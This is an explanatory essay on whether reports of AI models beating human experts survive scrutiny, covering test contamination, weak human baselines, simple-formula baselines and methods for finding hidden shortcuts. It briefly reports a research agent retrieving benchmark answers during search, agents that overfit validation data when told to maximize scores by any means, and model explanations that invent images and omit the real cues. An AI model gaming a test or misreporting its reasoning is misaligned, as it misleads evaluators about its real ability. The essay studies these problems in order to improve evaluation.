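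Medical tests can be much more exposed. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Yongjie Wang, Xinyue Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that an open-source agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions tested from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. On those questions, the agent's provisional choice was right 19% of the time before it retrieved the answer and 79% of the time one step later.

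Finding answers online doesn't always raise a model's score by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so copying from those pages can explain little of its success. It could still have seen some of the questions in training.

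Researchers can prevent such copying by blocking the sites that host the answers, keeping the test private, or having all agents search the same closed collection of documents. They should also publish the agents' search records so others can check which pages the agents opened.

### Why old tests have held up better than feared

Two studies from 2019 found that years of repeated use had damaged the standard tests less than many researchers had feared. One of them, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht and colleagues, rebuilt ImageNet's test set. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, models were less accurate on the new images but ranked in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If newer models had merely adapted to quirks of the old images, their gains should have been smaller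 on the new test. The drop in accuracy therefore probably reflects differences between the old and new images more than repeated use of the old ones.

Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which contestants could submit many attempts. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that a team's rank on the public test predicted its rank on the secret one remarkably well. Large test sets help explain this. Another possible reason is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements, which are less likely to be luck.

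Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including language modeling, while repeatedly checking their progress on the same validation data. A second agent could largely match the results using only the training data and a description of the winning method that was at most 32 tokens long. Such a short description can contain little information about quirks of the validation data, so most of the progress was probably real. But when the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on those data than on data the agents had never used.

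Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give a reason for more caution about language models. Many language-model benchmarks report scores on several tasks, which gives developers more information to exploit than a single total. They simulated an attacker who submitted thousands of random combinations of two existing models and used the feedback to build a final entry. On average over four benchmarks, the attacker falsely appeared to be the best in 95% of trials when it saw feedback on separate tasks, and in 48.5% when it saw only new record totals. They leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

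However, the 2019 studies do not reduce the concern about contamination. The image models in Recht's study learned from a training set separate from the test images, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of web text that can include the test. If contamination raised every model's score by five points, the models' ranking would stay the same, but each would gain five points on the experts.

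## Whether the experts had a fair test

Contamination and repeated attempts raise the model's score. A study can also create a gap by lowering the experts' score, for example by testing the wrong people or withholding information they would normally use. Both scores may then be measured correctly, but the difference between them is weak evidence of who is better at the job.

### How an expert baseline comes out too low

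The experts in a test may not be the people who normally do the work. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 real cases from a Chinese hospital. The doctors got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3, got it right 90.0% of the time. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, expert physicians scored 92% and three versions of ChatGPT scored 97% to 99%, which the researchers did not consider clear evidence that the models were better. The two studies used different cases, so comparing them doesn't show how much seniority affects scores, but the first study's results can only support a claim about junior doctors.

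Many comparisons also test too few experts. Researchers often calculate uncertainty from the number of questions alone, although the result also depends on which experts took part. The three radiology residents who took the ReXVQA test averaged 70.9%, but their scores were up to 12 points apart. If they were a random sample of residents, the 95% confidence interval for the average resident would run from about 56% to 86%, a range that includes MedGemma's score of 83.8%. Recruiting more residents would narrow the interval far more than adding questions.

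Time and incentives also affect how well people answer, while a model runs the same procedure on every question. An online worker paid a fixed sum per question earns more by answering fast, and a doctor with many practice cases to get through and no stake in the result may settle for the first plausible answer.

Researchers sometimes make the comparison look equal by giving both sides the same reduced information. A radiologist normally has the patient's history and earlier scans, and a doctor with a puzzling case can consult a reference work. Taking these away puts the experts at a disadvantage, because they have learned to rely on them, while a model trained on the reduced information has learned to work without them.

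The answer format can have a similar effect. Few doctors state their suspicions as percentages, so a doctor who ranks patients correctly may still get a poor Brier score. Experts often get no practice before the scoring begins, while a model may have trained on thousands of questions from the same source, as in the employment tribunal study, and learned how often each answer is right. Researchers could reduce this advantage by giving the experts practice questions with the answers.

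### What reviews of human baselines found

By the early 2020s, language models had passed the human scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) concluded that these comparisons did not justify the resulting claims of "superhuman" performance.

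In the comparisons reviewed, people and models had often answered different sets of questions, and some human scores were based on a small sample of the test. Details of the participants' pay, training and background were often missing. Some of the reference answers were also wrong. A person who answers such a question correctly loses a point, while a model trained on examples with similar errors can learn to reproduce them. The models are now obsolete, but testing better ones would not fix these faults, because they concern the human scores.

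Kevin Wei and colleagues extended the criticism to newer models in a 2025 position paper on human baselines. They drew up a checklist from research on measurement and applied it to 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. When a baseline is poorly documented, readers cannot tell whether it was too low.

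*HumanVQA* (2026), a more recent audit, examined 101 benchmarks for models that process images and text. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. Only one stated how much time people had, and only one stated their screen resolution. Readers of most of these reports therefore can't tell whether people had ten seconds with a small image or ten minutes with a large one.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. It also asks them to report any differences between the human test and the AI test.

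### Microsoft's diagnostic system and the generalists

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) announced that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of "a group of experienced physicians". In the system, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading hypothesis.

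*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or model then asks questions and orders tests, and a "gatekeeper", a language model with access to the case file, reveals only the requested findings. This is closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice question, because choosing what to ask is part of the task.

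The 21 physicians worked in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They attempted the 56 most recent cases, typing their questions into a chat window. On average they got 19.9% right, and the best got 41%.

Several features of the test probably lowered the experts' scores. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, and Fortune (2025) reported that they also could not use textbooks or ask colleagues. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to work quickly. Each expert completed about 36 unusually hard cases at an average of 11.8 minutes per case, or roughly seven hours in total.

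The choice of generalists may matter even more. Nori and colleagues give the example of a complex cancer, where a primary care doctor's job is to suspect the disease and refer the patient to an oncologist for diagnosis. The test scored only the final diagnosis, so a doctor who would have made the right referral could still fail. Because every patient had something seriously wrong, the test also could not measure false alarms, which are a large part of the risk in everyday practice.

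The company's defence is reasonable on several points. The cases are available online, so doctors with a search engine could have found the published answers, and some search engines now add AI-written summaries. Nori and colleagues also argue that no single doctor could master the full range of such cases, which is why hospitals have teams. They call their physician score a "first-order approximation" and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. Their paper is more careful than the announcement, where the phrase "experienced physicians" leaves out that all 21 were generalists.

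*Science* published a new version of the study on October 22, 2026, and this one measured the effect of the ban. The table combines the preprint's results with those in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | 2025 preprint | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, complex cases | 80% to 85.5%, depending on settings | 83% |
| Doctors without reference works | 19.9% | 22% |
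| Doctors with textbooks and online references | Not tested | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | Not tested | MAI-DxO 80%, doctors 47% |
| Specialists or teams of doctors | Not tested | Not tested |

Doctors scored 14 points higher when they could use references, so the ban on references accounted for a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap. The remaining 47 points are far too many to be explained by luck or missing textbooks. The system also beat doctors on the emergency cases, though by a smaller margin of 33 points, which partly answers the objection that it had only beaten them on unusual cases.

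Practice with the test explains little of the AI's advantage. Microsoft's researchers developed MAI-DxO on the 248 older cases, and the doctors had no comparable opportunity. But OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% on the full set in 2025 with a short, plain prompt and none of Microsoft's additions. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of the new version's improvement also came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Contamination is harder to dismiss. Most of the 56 test cases in the preprint had appeared after the models' training cutoffs, but newer models have later cutoffs and may have trained on more of the cases.

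The evidence therefore supports the claim that MAI-DxO beats generalists working alone, even when they can use reference works, at diagnosing simulated patients. Nobody has shown that it beats the specialists who would normally take over such cases. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the next study will test how well MAI-DxO sorts patients in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital, which should give better evidence about its use in practice.

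### The paper that the medical association disputed

Two months before the *Science* study, a much broader claim caused a dispute among doctors. In August 2026, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", as MATR's *AI Has Human Doctors Asking* (2026) reports. Its authors were the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla.

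*American Medical Association Fires Back* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes an argument, based on a survey of hundreds of studies, that AI already surpasses doctors at five basic tasks, including getting relevant information from patients, making diagnoses and managing chronic diseases. Its proponents expect AI alone to provide better care than doctors on the cognitive side of medicine, even when the doctors use AI, and they expect the gap to widen as models improve.

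John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments. He added that other evidence contradicted the conclusion, such as a study published in *Nature* in February that found most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from a chatbot.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Emanuel replied that the paper's prediction was for four years ahead and asked whether anyone doubted that AI would be far ahead of doctors by then. In September, Emanuel co-wrote an opinion piece with a narrower claim in its title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026).

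Whyte's first objection is strong against a claim about care, because a simulation can show that a model names the right disease more often than a doctor does, but not that its patients end up healthier. The second objection applies directly to the claim that AI is better at getting information from patients, because a model that diagnoses well from a complete record may still fail when a worried person leaves out the key symptom. Emanuel's reply defends the forecast but not the paper's claim about what AI can already do, which depends on whether the doctors in the underlying studies had a fair test.

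Some of the evidence comes from real cases rather than simulated ones. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study in *Science* that included cases from a Boston emergency department. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The researchers scored its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, which limits the leakage that comes from using a completed record. The patients had already received treatment, so the study couldn't measure whether the model would have improved their care.

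The physician Robert Wachter accepts more of the JAMA argument than the AMA does. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he agrees that AI will learn to accurately summarize the problem in a messy real case, but thinks the JAMA paper neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Better expert baselines couldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what patients want from a doctor.

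*Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, October 1, 2026) reports that the AMA and five specialty societies objected to descriptions of AI as smarter than physicians, saying that these diminish doctors' expertise. Whether the descriptions are disrespectful is a separate question from whether they are true.

### Why beating experts can be a low bar

Even a fair win over experts may be less impressive than it sounds, because very simple methods have been beating experts for decades. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, compared predictions that experts made about people by weighing the facts in their heads (clinical prediction) with predictions made by a formula or table from the same kinds of information (statistical prediction). Meehl found about 20 studies, on questions such as who would succeed in training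 or commit another crime. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all but one.

William Grove and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2000 with a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no consistent difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, perhaps because a vivid impression can outweigh more reliable facts.

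The formulas succeeded partly because they are consistent. A formula gives the same weight to the same fact every time, while a person's judgment varies with mood, fatigue and the previous case. Experts are still useful, because they were often as accurate as the formula and someone has to decide which facts to measure. But the results mean an AI model can beat clinicians by doing no more than a short formula would.

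A study therefore needs a simple baseline as well as the expert one, and many leave it out. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) found published health studies that used no baseline or only weak ones. In its case studies of PCR testing and heart disease, leaving out the baselines could have hidden that a more complex model did no better on new data.

In a well-known 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its questionnaire covers up to 137 items. They used records from Broward County, Florida, and asked 400 people recruited online to judge 50 defendants each from a short description. They also fitted a logistic regression with two variables, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

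| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting no new crime | about 55% |
| Average online participant | 62.1% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
| Formula with age and previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 67.0% |

(The participants' scores and the figure for COMPAS are for 1,000 defendants. On the full set of about 7,200, which the formula used, COMPAS scored 65.4%.)

The formula matched COMPAS using two facts found in any court file. If the company had published only a comparison with the average participant, COMPAS would have looked like an advance on human judgment. In the table, COMPAS beat the average participant by about three points but lost to the majority vote by about two. A study could honestly report either result, depending on how the researchers combined the human answers.

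These participants were not experts, but they learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they could earn a bonus for high accuracy. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But in three other datasets the algorithms beat the people, and the gap was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback. Feedback teaches people some of what a model learns in training, such as how common reoffending is in the test. If a study leaves out feedback, part of the model's lead may come from that difference.

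### When the experts score at chance

If experts do no better than guessing, as with the 25 AI researchers who scored 48.9% on pairs of research ideas, any method with a little predictive power will beat them. Such a win can't show that a model exceeds human expertise, because the experts' scores show no expertise on that test. The radiologists who lost to a text-only model scored well above chance, but the model could pass their test without the X-rays.

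Experts may score at chance because nobody can predict the outcome from the information provided, because the format prevents them from using what they know, or because they lack the skill. Comparing people with different amounts of expertise can help distinguish these explanations. In the study of human rights cases, law students who had studied the court did no better than computer science students, which suggests that the test didn't measure legal knowledge. Researchers can also give the experts the documents they would normally have and see whether their scores rise.

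A model that picks the better of two research ideas 64% of the time could still save money, even if no researcher can do better than chance, provided its accuracy holds up on new ideas. Its users would want to know whether it beats a simple rule, which the experts' score doesn't show.

The following invented results, from a test with two equally common answers, show how the simple baseline changes what a win over experts means.

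| Simple baseline | Experts | Model | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 64% | The model may be useful, but the test shows no expertise for it to exceed |
| 67% | 60% | 68% | The model beats the experts but adds almost nothing to a simple rule |
| 55% | 75% | 82% | The model beats people who have a real skill, unless a shortcut explains its score |

The model leads the experts by eight points in the second row and seven in the third. A reader who saw only the last two scores in each row would probably think the second model had done slightly better.

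## Looking for a shortcut that nobody has named

Most controls check for a cue that someone already suspects, such as the metal token on an X-ray or the word "not" in an argument. But a test can also contain shortcuts that nobody has thought of. In the employment tribunal study, removing 200 suspicious phrases barely lowered the model's score, because other words carried much the same information. Researchers therefore also need methods that don't require them to name the cue first.

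### Training a classifier on the test itself

Removing the image shows which questions a model can already answer without it, but not what a model could learn from patterns in the questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring that by training a model on the test set, which developers must never do with a model they want to score.

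One way to look for a shortcut that nobody has named is to split a benchmark's questions at random into five parts, train a small text-only language model on the questions and correct answers in four of them, and have it answer the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out once tests the model on every question without training it on that question first. The gain over the same model's score before training estimates how much the patterns in the test's text reveal about the correct answers.

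| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

The two benchmarks with large gains use question templates, which produced some odd patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. CV-Bench has a pattern that few reviewers would have thought to check for. In its questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are closer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and bookcases are closer in none of 42.

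An ordinary partial-input control can miss a shortcut that training exposes. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and about the same on MMStar, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training produced no gain, so GPT-4o's success probably came from general knowledge.

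As with the small model trained on forecasting questions, a large gain shows only that a shortcut is available. Brown and colleagues also found that a model can learn these shortcuts without access to the test. They trained a video model on 10,000 new questions, made from VSI-Bench's templates and videos of other rooms. Its score on the test rose by 20.4 points when it was given the test videos and by 18.8 points when it was not. A developer who reported only the 20.4-point gain would seem to have greatly improved the model's spatial reasoning.

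*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests more directly whether a model uses a cue. It studies benchmarks in which a model must find the error in a record of an AI agent's work. The researchers move a cue to another place in the record and leave the error where it was. If the model's answer changes, the cue caused the change. This method requires a suspected cue, which a classifier trained on the benchmark can identify.

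### Holding out whole sources

Researchers can also use external validation without suspecting a particular shortcut. Within a single collection, they can do it by keeping everything from one source, such as a website, in either the training data or the test data, without knowing which features would have revealed the source.

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) looked for such a shortcut in a large collection of news articles, each labeled reliable or unreliable by its website's rating. They compared logistic regression with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Guessing would score 50%.

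| Model and input | Articles split at random | Whole websites held out |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% |

They then shuffled the ratings among the websites, so that the labels had nothing to do with reliability. With a random split of the articles, RoBERTa still scored 95.0%. It could do that only by recognizing the websites, which makes its original score of 96.9% very weak evidence that it could judge reliability.

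Testing on one held-out group of websites is not enough for a dependable result. Across five splits, RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from below 60% to over 90%, and it did better on websites that resembled those in its training data. Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on articles from the following year and found no clear decline in accuracy as the time gap grew. A test on later data can therefore miss a shortcut if the same sources keep publishing in the same style.

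### Pairs that differ only in what should matter

Even a new source may share the old source's shortcuts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend altering test questions slightly so that the right answer changes. The altered versions of one question form a contrast set.

For example, one test asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One sentence correctly describes two similar dogs facing each other. It becomes false if an expert changes "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three", or replaces one of the photographs. Almost everything else stays the same, so a model that relies on some other feature will tend to repeat its old answer, which is now wrong. The expert can make these changes without knowing what that feature is.

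The main measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every altered version right. If each set has one original and one altered version with opposite answers, a model that ignores the change gets 50% of the questions right but has a consistency of zero. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language benchmarks and tested models that were then at or near the state of the art.

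| Task | Original questions | Altered questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Decide which word a phrase like "with forks" belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is a strict measure when sets are large. If a model gets each question right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of a set of three right only 34% of the time. The fall in the ordinary score is easier to interpret, provided the altered questions aren't harder. To check whether they were, researchers who had not written the alterations answered questions from four of the benchmarks. Their score on the film reviews was 94.3 on the original questions and 93.9 on the altered ones, and their largest drop on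 any of the four benchmarks was 6.8 points.

A low score on contrast sets reveals a problem, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has the skill, because nobody can write every possible alteration. Writing them is also slow. Experts spent one to three minutes on most alterations, which adds up to 17 to 50 hours for a thousand, and the grammar examples took about 15 minutes each. Language models could do some of this work, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns against having them check the pairs, because the checkers belong to the same family as the models being tested.

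In medicine, researchers can't edit a patient, so they have to match real patients instead, as in the hip-fracture study.

### An audit of a fake-news test

Verma, an independent researcher, combined several of these methods in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (September 2026). The paper examines a popular collection of 44,898 news articles on which many studies report accuracies above 98%. The genuine articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

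Verma first checked the obvious shortcuts. Each article has a subject label, and no label appears on both genuine and fake articles, so a classifier given only the label got a perfect score. "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of genuine articles and 0.04% of fake ones. With an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Without the subject label, logistic regression still had an F1 of 0.994, and removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered it only to 0.981.

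Verma then deleted the 1,000 words that carried the most weight, and F1 was still 0.926. Training on just 543 articles gave 0.933. The strongest signs of a genuine article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports. The strongest signs of a fake one included "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from web pages and picture credits. The shortcut was the publishers' whole style, so no list of forbidden words could remove it. Without these tests, someone might have concluded that the classifier had learned to detect false news.

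Verma then trained models on some subjects and tested them on others. For example, the genuine training articles were about US politics, and the genuine test articles were world news. The models included DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The table gives average precision (roughly, the share of alarms that were correct, averaged across alarm settings).

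| Model | Random split | Later articles | New subjects | Loss on new subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.9985 | 0.9897 | 0.9018 | 9.7 |
| Best linear model | 0.9995 | 0.9964 | 0.9475 | 5.2 |
| DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.8711 | 12.9 |

DistilBERT was the best model on the random split and the worst on new subjects, where its average precision fell 2.5 times as much as the best linear model's. In five training runs, its best result on new subjects was 0.923, below the linear model's 0.948.

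At its normal setting, DistilBERT did even worse. It called almost everything fake, and its F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.259. Part of the drop came from the mix of articles, because 46% were fake in the random test and only 12% in the new-subject test. When Verma restored the original mix, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.689 and the linear model's was 0.943. A developer would have had no warning of the drop, because DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on the validation articles, which came from the same subjects as the training data.

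Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements that professional fact-checkers had rated. The models' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". Some of the failure may come from the difference in length, since the statements average 18 words and the training articles average 415.

The audit doesn't show that stronger models generally rely more on shortcuts. It tested one small transformer without tuning it, and the new-subject test changed both the topics and some of the publications. Logistic regression also lost more than the best linear model, even though it was slightly weaker on the random split. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa lost more points than logistic regression on new websites but stayed 13 points ahead.

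### Why a stronger model may not help

Verma argues that the problem lies in what a model can learn from the data. In a simplified version of the collection, every article falls into one of two groups.

| | News-agency style | Web-outlet style |
|---|---|---|
| True | Many articles, labeled "real" | None |
| False | None | Many articles, labeled "fake" |

One possible rule checks whether the article is true, and another checks only its style. Training tries to reduce a model's average error on the articles:

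average error = (1/*n*) × Σ error(model's answer for article *i*, label of article *i*)

The two rules give the same answer for every article, so their average errors are identical. Adding more articles of the same kind or using a larger model would not change this. Training will tend to produce whichever rule is easier to learn, and recognizing a publisher's style is much easier than checking facts.

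Matched pairs, each with one true and one false article from the same publisher, would fill the empty cells. The style rule gives both articles in a pair the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. If a tenth of the collection were such pairs, the style rule would be wrong on 5% of all articles, and a model could lower its training error by learning the other rule.

The argument is sound for two rules that agree on every training example, though a model's earlier training or design could still make it favor the truth rule. Verma doesn't claim to have shown that no model could learn that rule. The argument also doesn't apply to a general model that has never trained on the collection and looks up the facts.

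In some collections the truth rule would even do worse. The study by Zhou and colleagues labeled articles by their website's rating, so an accurate *Daily Mail* report about a lawsuit counted as unreliable. A fact-checker who correctly judged that article would lose a point to a model that recognized the newspaper, so a model could beat experts on such a test because the experts judged the articles correctly.

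### When a check gives a false answer

A test can pass a partial-input control and still contain an easy shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this by adding code words to the sentence pairs in SNLI, the test built from photo captions. The first sentence in each pair gets A, C or E, and the second gets B, D or F.

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
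| **A** | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| **C** | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| **E** | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word appears once with every answer, so the code word is no help to a model that receives only one of the sentences. But a model that receives both can get every answer right from the code words alone.

Similarly, in the original test, a BERT classifier that received only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, closing 15% of the gap to a perfect score. Feng and colleagues call the noun a shortcut because it looks useless to people. In one example, the classifier received "camera" and a sentence about a boy crying, and correctly chose "contradicts", probably because children in photo captions smile at cameras.

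Heat maps are another way to look for an unexpected cue, but some kinds depend little on what the model has learned. They color the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model's answer, so a bright patch over a hospital's label would reveal the problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds by replacing what a network had learned with random numbers, which should completely change a useful map. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but passing this test doesn't guarantee that a map is useful.

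A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. The researchers trained networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, and told only some of them about possible cues. None of the explanation methods helped the people who had not been told. Only one method, which measures how much a model depends on a feature that the user specifies, helped those who had been told, and only when the cue was visible. Heat maps also highlighted cues that a model did not use.

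A language model's written reasoning is no more reliable for finding unnamed shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues found that when models were given no image, their explanations often described an invented one and left out the cues behind their answers.

Hiding part of the evidence can also make a sound model look faulty. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that blacking out pixels can itself bias the result. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a network that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, the network classified it as healthy, although the tumor was still visible. Someone could wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the covered areas, when the black patches had made the scan unlike anything in its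 training data.

Researchers can fill the covered part of an image with realistic content or retrain the model on partly covered images. Filling can introduce new cues, and retraining takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model. Sridhar and colleagues avoid retraining by fitting a small correction to the model's outputs. A simple check is to cover or replace random areas of the same size and see whether the answer changes as much, as in the COVID-19 study that swapped the left–right markers.

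The table below lists the main controls. Each has gaps, so a convincing comparison with experts needs several of them, and the ones that are easiest to run can come first.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | A trivial rule that does as well as the model | More complex shortcuts | Usually minutes of computing |
| Partial-input control | Answers that this model can already get without the evidence | Patterns it could learn with training; cues in the evidence itself | One more run of the model |
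| Classifier trained on the test | Patterns in the remaining input that this classifier can learn | Subtler patterns; cues that need both parts of the input | 36 minutes on one chip for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions |
| Swap test | Answers that ignore the evidence | Which part of the evidence the model uses | Replacement cases with known answers |
| Matching cases | Confounds that the researchers matched on | Confounds that nobody recorded | Detailed records; fewer usable cases |
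| Held-out sources, including external validation | Success that depends on recognizing the training sources | Cues that the new sources share | Data from many sources, and several splits |
| Contrast sets | Reliance on features that the tested changes leave alone | Changes that nobody tried; cues that the editing adds | 17 to 50 expert hours per 1,000 examples, sometimes far more |
| Dating every input | Inputs recorded after the moment of prediction | Wrong dates; outcomes that the model remembers from training | Reliable dates, and often the original documents |
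| New private questions, used once | Memorized answers and lucky selection | Shortcuts in how people write the questions | Writing and checking a new set each time |
| Live test | Knowledge of the outcome | Copied crowd forecasts; luck when there are few events | Waiting for the outcomes, sometimes for years |
| Heat map or written reasoning | Nothing on its own, though it may suggest a suspect | Whether the model used what the explanation points to | Usually minutes |

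## How much distrust the evidence justifies

Most people hear that an AI model has beaten experts before anyone has run these controls, so they have to decide how far to believe it without them. The argument for distrust is strong. The claim that a medical model read chest X-rays better than radiologists lost its support when a text-only model also beat them. The advantage of complex models at predicting civil wars almost disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Both claims had looked convincing, with good scores on data kept back from training. Shortcuts and lucky selection also raise scores, so they should be more common among the impressive results that make headlines than among others.

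The civil-war papers support that last step, since only those that claimed that complex models performed better had errors. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a blog post that discusses this audit, suggests a parallel with psychology experiments in which researchers want the control condition to do badly. A team that hopes to show its model is better has little reason to look for the strongest baseline. A new claim therefore deserves doubt until it passes a test that could have exposed a shortcut.

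### Known failures are not a failure rate

How much to doubt a claim that AI beats experts depends on how often such claims are wrong, and we can't learn that from a list of known failures. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. Critics expose half of the wrong ones, but only one in 20 of the sound ones gets a published confirmation, because confirmations attract less interest. Readers then see 100 failures and 40 confirmations, and might conclude that 71% of claims are wrong when only 20% are.

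The bias can also run the other way, because many claims contain faults that nobody has looked for. In an early version of their survey of leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University wrote that it was not a systematic review of a coherent sample of papers. Some of the reviews they collected do report the share of papers with faults, such as 91% in legal prediction. But reviewers may be more likely to audit a field they already distrust, and the 91% figure covers many kinds of fault, some of which may not have changed the papers' conclusions.

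Evidence of failure also goes out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines the gap between the models tested in academic evaluations and the best ones available at the time. If a study finds that an old model relies on a shortcut, a newer model may not, though any fault in the test itself remains.

### What systematic reviews have found

Reviewers get a better estimate when they define the set of studies before counting failures. In the civil-war audit, all four claimed wins depended on errors. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 40% to 100%, and it applies only to that field.

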